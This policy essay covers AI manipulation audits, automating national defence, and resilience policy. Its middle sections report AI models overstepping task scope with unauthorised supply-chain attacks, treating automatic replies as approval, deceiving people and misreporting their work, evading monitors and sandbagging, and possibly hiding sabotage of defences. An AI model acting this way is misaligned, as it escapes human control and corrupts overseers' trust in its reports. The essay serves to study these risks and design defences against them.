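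The changes in opinion probably fade faster at first, which would make the total smaller. If 85 per cent of each change vanished within days and the rest lasted, the civil servant's view would move by about 4 points in the first year. Neither number is a forecast, because Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, and they call for research on this.

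She would have great difficulty noticing the bias by herself. Suppose that a fair assistant's summaries favour data centre companies half the time and a biased one's favour them 52 per cent of the time. The typical random error in a sample of n summaries is about

√(0.25 / n)

With 100 summaries, the error is 5 percentage points, which is too large to reveal a bias of 2 points, but with 10,000 it falls to half a point and the bias is clear. One official may never see enough summaries to detect it, but an auditor who compared the work of a hundred officials could. The same audit would detect bias caused by either a foreign state's tampering or a misaligned model's own preferences.

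The auditor should include summaries from real work, since an AI that recognises a test may behave better during it. The ministry would have to check its most important decisions separately, because an average can miss a bias that appears only in them. An assistant that was fair on farming and transport but slanted every summary about cut-offs would look nearly unbiased overall. The ministry could also give the same documents to an assistant from another company and have someone investigate the differences, though the two might share a bias if the companies trained them on similar data.

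Officials who rely on AI for military advice may have only minutes to make such checks.

### When the fact-checker is the suspect

People who worry about an assistant's summary may ask an AI to check it, because checking by hand is slow. At five minutes per claim, checking the 37 claims that an AI made in a typical experimental conversation would take about three hours. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves used an automated system to check claims. They note that people already bring chatbots into political debates on social media.

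If the civil servant asks the same assistant to check its own summary, it can defend what it left out. A second product may be no better if it runs on the same underlying model. AI companies face this problem too. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) warns that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety tests. Human operators may then struggle to understand and verify the oversight. The paper calls for research on how to verify it but does not offer a proven method.

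State propaganda can create the same false reassurance without any misaligned AI. Anthropic describes how a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Claude to write stories that a network of outlets then repeated. A reader who looked for confirmation would find it in other outlets that were repeating the same source.

The civil servant can guard against a dishonest AI checker by verifying a random sample of the claims it approved. If 5 per cent of those claims are false, she has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one with 20 checks, and a 95 per cent chance with 60. She has to draw the sample herself, because an AI that chose it could pick only true claims.

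This method cannot reveal arguments that the assistant left out, since an omission contains no claim to check. To find omissions, she should draw 20 of the 400 original responses at random and check whether the summary treats them fairly. If the assistant has misrepresented a tenth of the responses, she has about an 88 per cent chance of drawing at least one of them. She should take the responses directly from the ministry's own files, not through the assistant. If the respondents signed them digitally, she could also tell whether the text had changed.

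Random checks let a person do in an afternoon a job that otherwise only AI could finish. They are less reassuring against a far superhuman AI, which might mislead the person with a summary that looks fair but influences them in ways they could not recognise.

### Who decides what is manipulation

An office that protects people from false beliefs has to decide which beliefs are false, and a government could use that power against its critics. According to El Financiero, the Trump administration made a similar argument, that such offices restricted free speech, when it dismantled the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and the intelligence agencies' Foreign Malign Influence Center. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* (2026) notes that Russia, China and Iran continued their secret campaigns while Washington cut back. Bret Schafer of the Institute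 for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, told El Financiero that American defences had shrunk as the attackers' abilities grew.

The dispute over data centres shows why the objection deserves an answer. A Chinese network campaigned against them, but Americans can oppose a data centre for their own reasons, such as the price of electricity. An official who wanted one built could dismiss a real resident's complaint as Chinese propaganda. A government worried about AI manipulation could instead accuse her of repeating what a chatbot had told her. That accusation would be even harder to disprove, because her conversations are private.

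Tools for removing posts can also silence the people they are meant to protect. MLex's *OpenAI says it disrupted AI use in Chinese operation against Japanese PM* (2026) reports that a Chinese operation used thousands of fake accounts to report dissidents' accounts to the platforms. A rogue AI with enough accounts could use the same tactic against people who warned about it. A government office with the power to remove posts would be an even more valuable target, especially if it used AI to decide which ones to remove.

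Closing the government's offices leaves private companies to do much of the judging. X decides which accounts to suspend, and OpenAI and Anthropic decide which users are running covert campaigns. They publish some of their evidence, but the public can't vote them out.

Some designs avoid a central judge. On X's Community Notes, volunteers write corrections to posts and other volunteers rate them. The system publishes a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. A simplified version predicts the share of a group that will approve a note as

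h + v × b

Here h is the note's general helpfulness, b is its political bias, and v is +1 for one political camp and −1 for the other. If 90 per cent of the left and 10 per cent of the right approve a note, its h is 0.5 and its b is 0.4. If 70 per cent of each camp approves another note, its h is 0.7 and its b is zero. In a simple vote where four-fifths of the voters were on the left, the first note would win by 74 per cent to 70. The system ranks notes by h, so it places the second note higher.

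This makes it difficult for a government or a majority to impose its view, and it fits Vitalik Buterin's rule that a defence should not assume the right people are in charge. But an attacker can pretend to belong to both camps. If there are 100 raters on the right, 200 fake right-wing accounts that approve the first note would raise its approval on the right from 10 to 70 per cent and its h to 0.8, above the second note's. Anthropic found that a Turkish company had built a platform with about 1,000 fake accounts for use in Malaysian politics, including software to make each account look real before it became active. So a crowd can replace a central judge only if most of its members are real people.

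Platforms could check that users are people without making them post under their own names. A trusted organisation could verify that someone is a person and issue a cryptographic credential that proves this to a platform without revealing who they are. A dissident could then rate notes without giving her name to a government. This still depends on whoever issues the credentials, but several competing issuers would be harder to capture than one. X also still controls its own system, and outsiders can check how it ranks notes only while it publishes the code and data.

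Community Notes would also have been too slow for the Senate video if the volunteers had needed a day to agree. A public warning about an account's location can appear at once and leaves readers free to judge the post. Private conversations need a different safeguard, since a government that read them all to look for manipulation would gain the power that critics fear. Users could instead donate conversations to independent auditors, who would look for biases too small for any single user to detect. A few thousand volunteers could supply the 10,000 answers the auditors need, though people who distrust their assistants may be more likely to volunteer than people already influenced by theirs.

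## Automating national defence with AI

Suppose two people are on duty in a power grid's control room at 3 a.m. when an intruder starts moving from one machine to the next. An AI that can disconnect infected machines might stop the attack before either of them has read the alert. It needs access to the whole network, authority to cut off parts of it and permission to act before anyone approves. If the AI is misaligned, it can use the same access and authority to black out the region.

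Automating national defence with AI may prevent a rival state's attack from succeeding while making the country more likely to lose control of its own systems. Measures such as valve wheels and air filters rarely carry this kind of risk. They may fail to help against either a rival state or rogue AI, but they seldom make the other more dangerous.

### The case for speed

Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the United States, think the country's defence planning is too slow for AI. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) write that a country's defences used to develop about as fast as science gave its adversaries new options. Those defences take a long time to develop. Builders started the first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expect to finish it in 2031, and even a modest change to a nuclear warhead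 typically takes a decade.

AI has already sped up research in some fields. Between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of computer predictions for the most complex proteins rose from about 14 to 32 per cent. Generous and colleagues calculate that, at that rate, researchers would have needed until the 2070s to match what the AI system AlphaFold has since achieved. If a rival's weapons research accelerates in the same way, defences that take decades to build could be obsolete by the time they are delivered.

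They also expect a government with powerful AI to be able to make decisions in real time. They don't call for fewer human checks, but a country whose officials take a day to decide would be at a disadvantage against one whose systems decide in seconds. Their main proposal is an "AI Factory for Defense Science", a large computer on which AI agents would search for new threats and for defences against them. The agents wouldn't need authority to act, because people could test their ideas before using them.

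Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, proposes a "digital immune system" of defensive AI that acts by itself, "before humans even know something is wrong". Banks already use AI to flag fraudulent payments within milliseconds. Nouri would put similar models inside the control systems of power grids, to look for unusual voltages or hidden software, and inside DNA synthesis machines, where they could halt production. He argues that export controls and AI companies' safeguards can't keep up with a technology that is cheap to copy.

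The bank example is encouraging, but a bank can release a wrongly blocked payment the next day, while patients may die if a hospital loses power by mistake. Nouri says that defensive AI must itself be secure because it will be embedded deep in critical infrastructure. But most of the precautions he lists are against outsiders tampering with it, and they would do less about a model that was already misaligned when it was installed.

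Recent tests support his worry about fast attackers. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberate way in. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

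The conditions of AISI's cyber range test favoured the attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and that a setup error gave them a better starting position than it intended. The network had automated protection, but no person or AI was responding to the intrusion, so the test can't show that human defenders are too slow.

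A rough comparison with a real incident suggests that people would currently respond in time, though only just. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training reached the internet when it should have been offline. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. The response took about two and three-quarter hours in total, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run through Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

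AI attackers are getting faster. GPT-6 Astra typically needed 42.6 hours, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released about ten weeks later, needed 15.4. Another speedup by the same factor would cut the fastest run to less than two hours, and defenders who took two and three-quarter hours would be too late. Defenders could save some of that time without giving AI more authority. When AISI discovered in July that agents in one of its tests were acting against real people, it contained the incident within about an hour.

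### What permissions make possible

Giving a defensive AI wide powers can be dangerous even if nobody can say what would make it misuse them. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, note that experts don't agree on which abilities or tendencies would lead to a loss of control. They therefore concentrate on three things that people can decide for themselves:

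- The deployment context is the AI's job and the place where it does it.
- Its affordances are the means it has to affect the world, such as an email account or a connection to a switch.
- Its permissions are the actions it may take with those means.

An AI that only transcribes an army's old documents poses little danger, even though it works for the military, while one that helps the army select targets is much more dangerous. The advice for both is to follow the principle of least privilege from security engineering, which means granting each AI only the permissions its task requires.

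A power grid operator might let the AI disconnect office computers but not substations, and no more than ten machines an hour. If an attack infected machines faster than that, staff would be tempted to raise the limit. Stix and colleagues warn that a future AI may manipulate people into granting it more permissions. An emergency would give a misaligned AI a good opportunity to do this, and if it monitors the network, it could exaggerate the emergency.

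A deployment can be considered high-stakes if a malfunction could do severe harm and if the system is so complex, and leaves so little time to respond, that a fault may spread before people can stop it. Lack of time is also the main reason to automate, so a fast AI is often most useful where its mistakes are hardest to correct.

Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to push society towards a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems already have, or could get, the access and permissions to cause a loss of control, and only a trigger is missing. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. Even a perfectly aligned AI could malfunction, as a router in Arkansas did when it helped to ground the country's flights. Stix and colleagues would reject some uses of AI whatever the benefits, including direct control of nuclear weapons.

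They don't quantify the risk, but they think society will probably reach the state of vulnerability unless it manages these pressures strategically. They consider it highly unlikely that society will never face a threat of losing control. They also say that restricting an AI's means and permissions reduces risk "all else being equal", but that condition may not hold in a conflict. If restrictions on the AI let a foreign intruder take over the grid, the grid's owners have lost control of it anyway.

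### Models that exceed their task

Least privilege is simplest to apply when the AI stays within its permissions. Otherwise it depends entirely on technical barriers. AISI reported in July 2026 that it found cheating in all of its tests of cyber ability, and in September it published a test of how far OpenAI's newest model would go beyond its instructions.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes a test in which AISI gave GPT-6 Astra and two older models a security task inside a simulation and recorded whether they attacked software outside the task's scope. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software they rely on, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

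The attacks touched no live systems. AISI was testing the model before its public release and had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. The main limitation, according to AISI, is that the model may have noticed signs that it was in a simulation and changed its behaviour. AISI considers it possible, based on the transcripts and earlier incidents, that the model would attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

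Poor instructions explain only part of this. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) notes that nobody had told the models to stay off the internet in AISI's July test, in which agents acted against real people. But when AISI rewrote the instructions in the simulation to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets.

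GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before acting, which the older models never did. The automatic reply was to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. An approval step can therefore fail to keep people in charge. If the AI running a power grid asks whether it may disconnect a city and gets an automatic reply, no person has approved the action. The system should treat every answer except an explicit yes from a named person as a refusal.

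Because the classifiers were off, the results are little help in predicting what ordinary users of the model will see. They may be more relevant to national defence. Hugging Face's investigators found in July that commercial safeguards blocked their work, so a government's cyber defenders would probably want a version of the model without them.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a more favourable account of the same model, reporting that it stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra was flagged for more serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

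A LessWrong post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, concludes from the uneven improvement that OpenAI trained away the failures it knew about and left their cause in place. The rate of bad behaviour fell from 55.4 per cent to zero in a trap based on ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face breach, but only by a factor of two or three in realistic work. Another possible explanation is that training works better on behaviour that is easy to recognise. The results from OpenAI and AISI can both be right, since a model might overstep less often in office programming and more often in a security task. A defence ministry should give more weight to the security task.

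On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. According to Mint, the model also relied on outside tools when this was unsafe.

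Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to put in less effort when a task becomes difficult. OpenAI had to choose between a more persistent model and one that reliably stayed within bounds. Defenders face the same choice. They want an AI that keeps looking for an intruder after several searches find nothing, but a more persistent AI may also be more likely to access systems without permission.

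Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training its most capable systems after cutting off their internet access, and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. If an AI tells the control room that it has removed an intruder, the staff also need to know about any machines it couldn't check.

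### When the AI builds the defences

An AI with no authority over the grid can still weaken it by designing the grid's defences badly. In the discussion of Vitalik Buterin's essay, abramdemski warned that misaligned AIs might produce poor defences or none. Tom Davidson proposed comparing an AI's 50 best ideas with a list from human experts. They and others disagreed about whether anyone would notice the sabotage.

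Kokotajlo thinks a misaligned AI could easily hide its neglect of the few defences that would stop a takeover by working conspicuously on many other impressive ones. He compares this with OpenAI's conduct. If outside experts listed the ten best ways to keep the company from gaining unaccountable power, he thinks it quite plausible that OpenAI would be doing none of them. Hardly anyone would treat this as proof of bad intent, because there is no agreement on what the company ought to be doing.

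Davidson replies that sabotage is risky for the AI. If people catch it missing an idea it should have had, they can train it to stop holding back, which might also remove its misalignment. He expects employees to want good defences because they don't want to die, though he admits they may not bother.

A missing idea is stronger evidence of sabotage if an honest AI would have been unlikely to miss it. Suppose that the staff think there is a 10 per cent chance that their AI is sabotaging its work. The experts then think of an important defence that is not on the AI's list, and that a saboteur would certainly have left out. The staff's suspicion should rise to only about 13 per cent if an honest AI would have missed the defence three times out of four, but to 69 per cent if an honest AI would have missed it just one time in 20.

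Davidson's check therefore works best when the AI is good enough that it should think of a defence and human experts can think of it too. This is the case for moderately capable AI in many fields. A far superhuman AI could leave out defences that no human expert would think of, and comparing the two lists would not reveal the omission.

The check also requires somebody willing to act on it. Lukas Finnveden argues that OpenAI would respond if the US government and most of civil society demanded reforms, but not if a few charities did. He thinks a company's control over its AI is more like the first case, as long as the whole company is suspicious. Kokotajlo accepts this. He had been imagining leaders who trust their AI and worry about China, with only a few junior employees in doubt. A government that buys defensive AI because it fears a rival could easily be in that position.

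People can also test the defence itself without relying on a list of ideas. An engineer can blow smoke through an air filter and measure what comes out, whoever designed the filter. Testing works less well for software, because a flaw may appear only under conditions the tester never tries. Thane Ruthenis thinks that even a mathematical proof would not make a superintelligence's tools safe, since the superintelligence could exploit errors in the program that checks the proof or in people's understanding of what it proves.

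There is little sign so far that AI sabotages defensive work unprompted. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They confirmed no cases of sabotage. Two Claude models often refused to take part in some of the work, which delays a project but is at least visible to the researchers.

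These models are older than GPT-6 Astra, and newer models may be better at hiding sabotage. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on tests without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. The model was following instructions, so these tests show that it has this ability but don't show whether it would choose to use it. Still, people who check an AI's defensive work shouldn't assume that its written reasoning will reveal sabotage.

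### How much to automate

An invented model makes the trade between the two dangers easier to see. Let a be the share of a country's defence that AI runs without human approval, and suppose that the expected loss is

10(1 − a)² + 10a²

The first term is the harm from a rival that outpaces human defenders, and the second is the harm from losing control of the country's own defensive AI. Because both terms are squared, the first steps of automation greatly reduce the danger from the rival and add little risk of losing control, while the last steps add a lot of that risk and reduce the danger from the rival only slightly. The loss is 10 if AI runs none or all of the defence, and it is lowest, at 5, if AI runs half.

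Now suppose that the country hardens its systems in ways that need no AI, and that this halves the harm from the rival. The expected loss becomes

5(1 − a)² + 10a²

The best share of defence to automate falls to one third, and the loss falls to about 3.3. If the country kept half of its defence automated, the loss would still fall to 3.75, so most of the benefit comes from the hardening itself and the rest from being able to hand less to AI.

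Much of what the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommended after the Zero Energy results is hardening of this kind. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the centre's advice includes taking systems off the internet if they don't need it, disconnecting old ones that nobody can repair or monitor, and keeping tested backups. Peter Haigh, the centre's deputy chief technology officer, said that only the urgency of this advice was new.

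A country could instead make its defensive AI safer. If this halved the second term, the loss would again be about 3.3, but the best share to automate would rise to two thirds. If the country automated that share and its AI was in fact as dangerous as before, its expected loss would be about 5.6, more than it started with. This mistake would be worse than wrongly believing that the hardening had worked. The expected loss would be the same in both cases, but if the hardening failed, most of the harm would come from a rival government, which can still negotiate.

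If the rival automates its attacks and the first term triples to 30(1 − a)², the best share to automate rises to three quarters and the loss rises to 7.5. The government would be right to automate more, even though its own AI would then cause most of the loss, about 5.6.

The model treats the two dangers as separate, but a rival could take over the defensive AI and turn it against its owners. If this adds 5a² to the original loss, the best share to automate falls from one half to 0.4 and the loss rises from 5 to 6. The model also omits a reason to automate more, which is that automated defence may stop a rogue AI that attacks from outside.

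The model also adds up harms that may not be comparable. A country can rebuild after most attacks but might never recover from a loss of control, and an average hides that difference. The smooth curve may be wrong too, since an AI that runs one per cent of the defence could still do enormous harm if that one per cent includes control of the national grid. The choice of what to automate may therefore matter more than the total share.

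### What each use requires

The table compares four defensive uses of AI by the authority they need.

| Use | Access | What the AI does without approval | What could go wrong if it is misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code repair | The software it works on | Nothing, if people review and install the repairs | It leaves a flaw or adds one |
| Monitoring | A view of the whole network, with no power to change it | Raises alarms | It hides an intruder or invents one |
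| Automatic response | Control over machines and connections | Disconnects equipment | It cuts off services or the people supervising it |
| Weapons | Sensors and weapons | Attacks targets | It kills people, which nobody can reverse |

Of the defensive tasks AI could take on, repairing code requires giving it the least authority, and the programmes that give selected defenders access to powerful AI can let people decide whether to install each repair. Human review may become less careful when repairs are urgent. Haigh wants organisations to deal with flaws within hours, and an operator who has to install 50 repairs by the evening may stop reading them. Automatic tests can show that a repair hasn't broken anything, but they are less likely to reveal a new flaw that an AI has hidden in it.

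Monitoring gives the control room much of the speed that Nouri wants. The AI can check every machine at once and alert the staff within seconds, but the staff still decide whether to disconnect anything. The main danger is that the AI detects an intruder and doesn't report it. A second monitor from a different company would reduce this risk, unless both models had learned the same bad behaviour. The operator could also run the monitor on equipment that receives data from the grid but can't send commands back.

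Automatic response is the first of these uses that lets the AI act on the grid directly. It also makes false alarms disruptive. If a grid has 1,000 substations and the AI needlessly disconnects each one once every 1,000 days, one substation goes offline by mistake every day on average. An attacker could cause many more of these failures by making healthy equipment look infected, without breaking into the switches.

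The operator can limit the harm by letting the AI take only temporary steps in the first few minutes, when people are too slow, and leaving later decisions to people. For example, if the AI disconnected a substation, it could reconnect automatically after ten minutes unless a person extended the order. A false alarm would then cut power for ten minutes instead of however long it takes to send out an engineer. A real intruder would also get a second chance after ten minutes, so somebody has to be awake and able to judge the alert by then.

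Temporary steps aren't possible with weapons, because a missile strike can't be undone. Speed is still a strong reason to automate a few weapons. Guns that protect ships from incoming missiles can already fire automatically because sailors can't react in time. Such a gun stays on its ship, has a short range and does one job, so a faulty or misaligned AI could do only limited harm with it.

A general-purpose robot has no such limits. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) recommend steering robot makers towards specialised designs and banning combinations of abilities that are too risky. They exclude warfare between states and focus mainly on civilian robots that a hostile government or a rogue AI could take over, but the same reasoning applies to an army's own machines. They add that a country would need trained people to restore its services after such an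 attack, and may have too few if robots have taken over the work. The two people in the control room should therefore keep practising how to run the grid without the AI.

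## Whether resilience is a no-regrets policy and a uniquely robust one

The two people in the grid's control room earn their wages on quiet nights too, and a drill costs the same in a year without an attack. A government has to decide whether this money is well spent and whether another policy would do more with it. The case for resilience can rest on any of four claims:

1. Resilience is worth its cost even if no AI threat ever comes, which would make it a no-regrets policy.
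2. Resilience is the best policy in every possible future.
3. Resilience does acceptably well in most futures, which would make it a robust policy.
4. No other policy is as robust.

Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. A smoke alarm is worth buying, for example, but that doesn't make it a better purchase than a lock.

### If no AI threat comes

Many protective measures have other uses. Jackson (2026) points out in the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that stronger biosecurity would help against natural diseases even if AI never caused an outbreak. Backups and paper records were useful during the outages of November 2026, which came from faulty maintenance.

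Whether a measure pays for itself also depends on how much of it a country buys. Suppose a water utility stores chlorine and fuel. Each extra day's supply costs $10,000 a year to keep, and a day without water would cost the town $1 million. If storms and breakdowns create a 2 per cent chance each year that the utility will need a third day's supply, that supply saves $20,000 a year on average and is worth buying. If the chance of needing a tenth day's supply is only 0.5 per cent, that supply saves $5,000 a year on average and is worth buying only if AI or war raises the chance by at least 0.5 percentage points.

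The first few days of supplies are a no-regrets purchase, but the months of supplies that a town might need against a hidden rogue AI are not. Requiring robots to get a weekly authorisation to keep working is probably not a no-regrets policy either, since the requirement has little use if no person or AI tries to take them over.

### Losing the sprint

Jackson also argues that resilience can help a country compete. He considers futures between human extinction and limitless abundance, where AI is very useful but keeps causing accidents. He builds on Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in nuclear plants and other complex systems. Perrow argued that when many parts interact quickly and closely, some accidents are inevitable however good the safety devices are. Jackson expects AI agents to make such accidents a normal part of life.

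Jackson argues that countries compete in five races: to develop AGI, to use AI throughout the economy, to dominate the world market for it, to apply it in the military, and to avoid a large disaster as others cut corners on safety. People often picture the race to AGI as a sprint. Jackson adds a marathon that starts when the sprint ends, in which countries accumulate the benefits of AI minus the costs of its accidents. A country that loses the sprint could win the marathon if it handles accidents better. He gives the example of a runner-up whose accident costs are 5 per cent lower than the sprint winner's.

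Some invented figures show when so small an advantage is enough. Suppose that AI is worth 100 a year to each country, that accidents cost the winner c a year and the runner-up 0.95c, and that the runner-up starts three years late. As long as the winner is gaining from AI, the runner-up overtakes it after

t = 3(100 − 0.95c) / 0.05c

years.

| Winner's accident costs per year | Winner's net gain per year | Runner-up's net gain per year | When the runner-up overtakes |
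|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 81 | After 243 years |
| 50 | 50 | 52.5 | After 63 years |
| 90 | 10 | 14.5 | After about 10 years |
| 103 | −3 | 2.15 | Ahead from the start |

The argument is strong if accidents cancel out most of what AI is worth, and very weak otherwise. Jackson himself says resilience becomes more important as the risks grow, and that the costs of AI incidents so far have been relatively modest. The table also omits the cost of resilience. If the runner-up spent 2 a year on it, overtaking a winner with accident costs of 90 would take 15 years instead of 10.

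The winner could also copy the runner-up's precautions, which Jackson would encourage. And the marathon takes place only if winning the sprint doesn't let a country dominate all the others. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that winning would. Jackson's argument therefore supports the claim that resilience does well in many middling futures. He says it is not an argument against prevention.

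### Choosing the smallest regret

Governments often plan around a single forecast, which works badly when experts disagree as much as they do about AI. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, warns that officials may either do nothing because they can't agree on the assumptions, or agree on a plan that fails when the future turns out differently. He recommends robust decision making, which tests each strategy against hundreds of plausible futures to find where it fails. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, similarly argue that leaders should be ready to adapt their plans whether they are bullish or bearish about AI.

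Minimax regret is a simple rule for choosing a policy without a forecast. A policy's regret in a given future is its loss minus the loss under the best policy for that future. The rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

The table applies the rule to three policies. Prevention at the source means work on AI itself, such as alignment research and limits on dangerous development. The losses are invented numbers on a scale from 0 to 100, with the regrets in brackets.

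| Policy | Rival's attack | Moderately capable rogue AI | Far superhuman rogue AI | Largest regret | Largest regret without far superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience | 40 (15) | 30 (10) | 90 (50) | 50 | 15 |
| Military lead | 25 (0) | 70 (50) | 95 (55) | 55 | 50 |
| Prevention at the source | 70 (45) | 20 (0) | 40 (0) | 45 | 45 |

Across all three futures, prevention has the smallest maximum regret, at 45. If the government leaves out the future with far superhuman AI, resilience has the smallest by a wide margin, which makes it the robust choice even though it isn't the best policy in either remaining future.

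Two officials could agree on every number in this table and still choose different policies, because only one of them thinks it is worthwhile to plan for a far superhuman AI. Much of the dispute over resilience is of this kind. Yudkowsky and Soares care most about the far superhuman case, where resilience does worst, while Jackson deliberately sets that case aside.

Minimax regret also ignores how likely each future is. Suppose far superhuman AI has probability q and the other two futures are equally likely. The average loss is then 35 + 55q with resilience and 45 − 5q with prevention, so an official should choose resilience if they put q below one in six and prevention if they put it higher.

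A small change in the numbers can also reverse the result. If resilience reduced the loss from far superhuman AI to 84 instead of 90, its largest regret would be 44 and it would win with all three futures included. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix et al., 2025) distinguishes a bounded loss of control, which people can still contain at great cost, from a strict one, which is permanent and ends in human extinction. If the security engineering that Gruetzemacher proposes in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* made even a few otherwise permanent losses of control containable, 84 might be the right estimate of the loss with resilience.

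Adding a policy nobody wants can also change which policy the rule favors. Suppose someone proposes a surprise attack on the rival, with losses of 10 if the rival was about to attack and 90 and 95 in the other two futures. The lowest possible loss if the rival attacks is now 10, so prevention's regret in that future rises from 45 to 60. Resilience now wins with a largest regret of 50, and the surprise attack comes last with 70. A government shouldn't prefer resilience to prevention just because someone proposed a reckless attack, so it should use the rule to find a policy's weak points and not to make the final decision.

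#### Mixing policies

A government can also split its money. If half goes to resilience and half to prevention, and each loss is the average of the losses under those two policies, the losses are 55, 25 and 65. The largest regret drops to 30, much lower than under any single policy.

However, an even mix of military lead and prevention does slightly better, with a largest regret of 27.5. Military lead is the best policy against a rival and prevention is the best against rogue AI, so each covers the other's weakness. Resilience is fairly good against both a rival and a moderately capable rogue AI, but that breadth is less valuable once prevention covers rogue AI.

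The averages probably understate what a small resilience budget can do, since the first steps, such as keeping offline backups, are often the cheapest. If these steps cut the mixed policy's loss in a rival's attack from 55 to 50, the policy's largest regret would be 25, and resilience would be the better option to combine with prevention. The case for including resilience in a mix therefore depends on how much its cheapest measures reduce losses.

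### When solving one problem worsens another

The table treats each future as if the government's policy had no effect on whether it happens. That is unrealistic. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a US Senate subcommittee that AGI could cause five kinds of trouble:

- It could produce a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so effective that the victim can't strike back.
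- It could shift the balance of power towards countries that adopt it well, even if they didn't invent it.
- It could help people without expertise to develop dangerous weapons.
- It could become an independent actor that resists being turned off.
- The race to build it could make countries misjudge one another and start a war.

In NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of his work on the subject, Mitre stresses that progress on one problem could unintentionally make another worse. For example, a country that races to build a wonder weapon before its rival makes the race more dangerous. Automating defence, as the earlier model of automation showed, also reduces some of the danger from a rival but increases the risk of losing control.

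Resilience would help with the first four problems, but it could also contribute to instability. In the formula for a first strike, an attacker with a one in two chance of destroying its enemy's arsenal needs a prize worth more than 2I + D, where I is the cost of attacking and D is the damage from retaliation. If I is 10 and D is 100, that threshold is 120. If the attacker hardened its cities and networks enough to halve D, the threshold would fall to 70, and its rival might reasonably wonder why it was preparing to withstand retaliation.

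The danger disappears if the rival also makes its arsenal harder to destroy. If this halves the attacker's chance of success to one in four, the prize has to be worth more than 190 to justify an attack, even with D at 50. Resilience is therefore more stabilising when both sides have it, which is a reason to share some defensive methods with a rival.

In a video published with his testimony, Mitre says the US government should have plans ready both for a loss of control and for China unexpectedly getting ahead. A stockpile or a manual cut-off could be part of both plans, but officials would still have to check that preparing for one event doesn't make the other more likely.

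### Other policies that help in many futures

Resilience is unique only if no alternative does as well across the same range of futures. At least four policies are serious competitors.

| Policy | Against a rival state's AI | Against a moderately capable rogue AI | Against a far superhuman rogue AI | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights | Useful if the rival would steal the model | Useful if the AI tries to copy itself | Doubtful | Developers' security |
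| Alignment research | Little use if the AI obeys the rival | Useful | Very useful if it works | Solving a scientific problem |
| Incident reporting | Useful | Useful | Useful only as an early warning | Someone acting on the reports |
| Verified limits on development | Useful | Useful | Very useful | Agreement between rivals |
| Resilience | Useful | Useful | Perhaps little use | Money and upkeep |

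Securing a model's weights works against both a foreign spy and a model trying to escape. If the weights fill 1,000 gigabytes and the developer lets only 2 gigabytes a day leave its network, either would need 500 days to copy them out. But this security doesn't stop a rival from training its own model, and it is useless once a developer has published the weights. Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can reverse such a release.

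Alignment research makes misaligned AI less likely but does little to protect against a rival's AI that obeys its government. If researchers publish their results, the rival's AI may become less likely to escape but also more reliable as a weapon.

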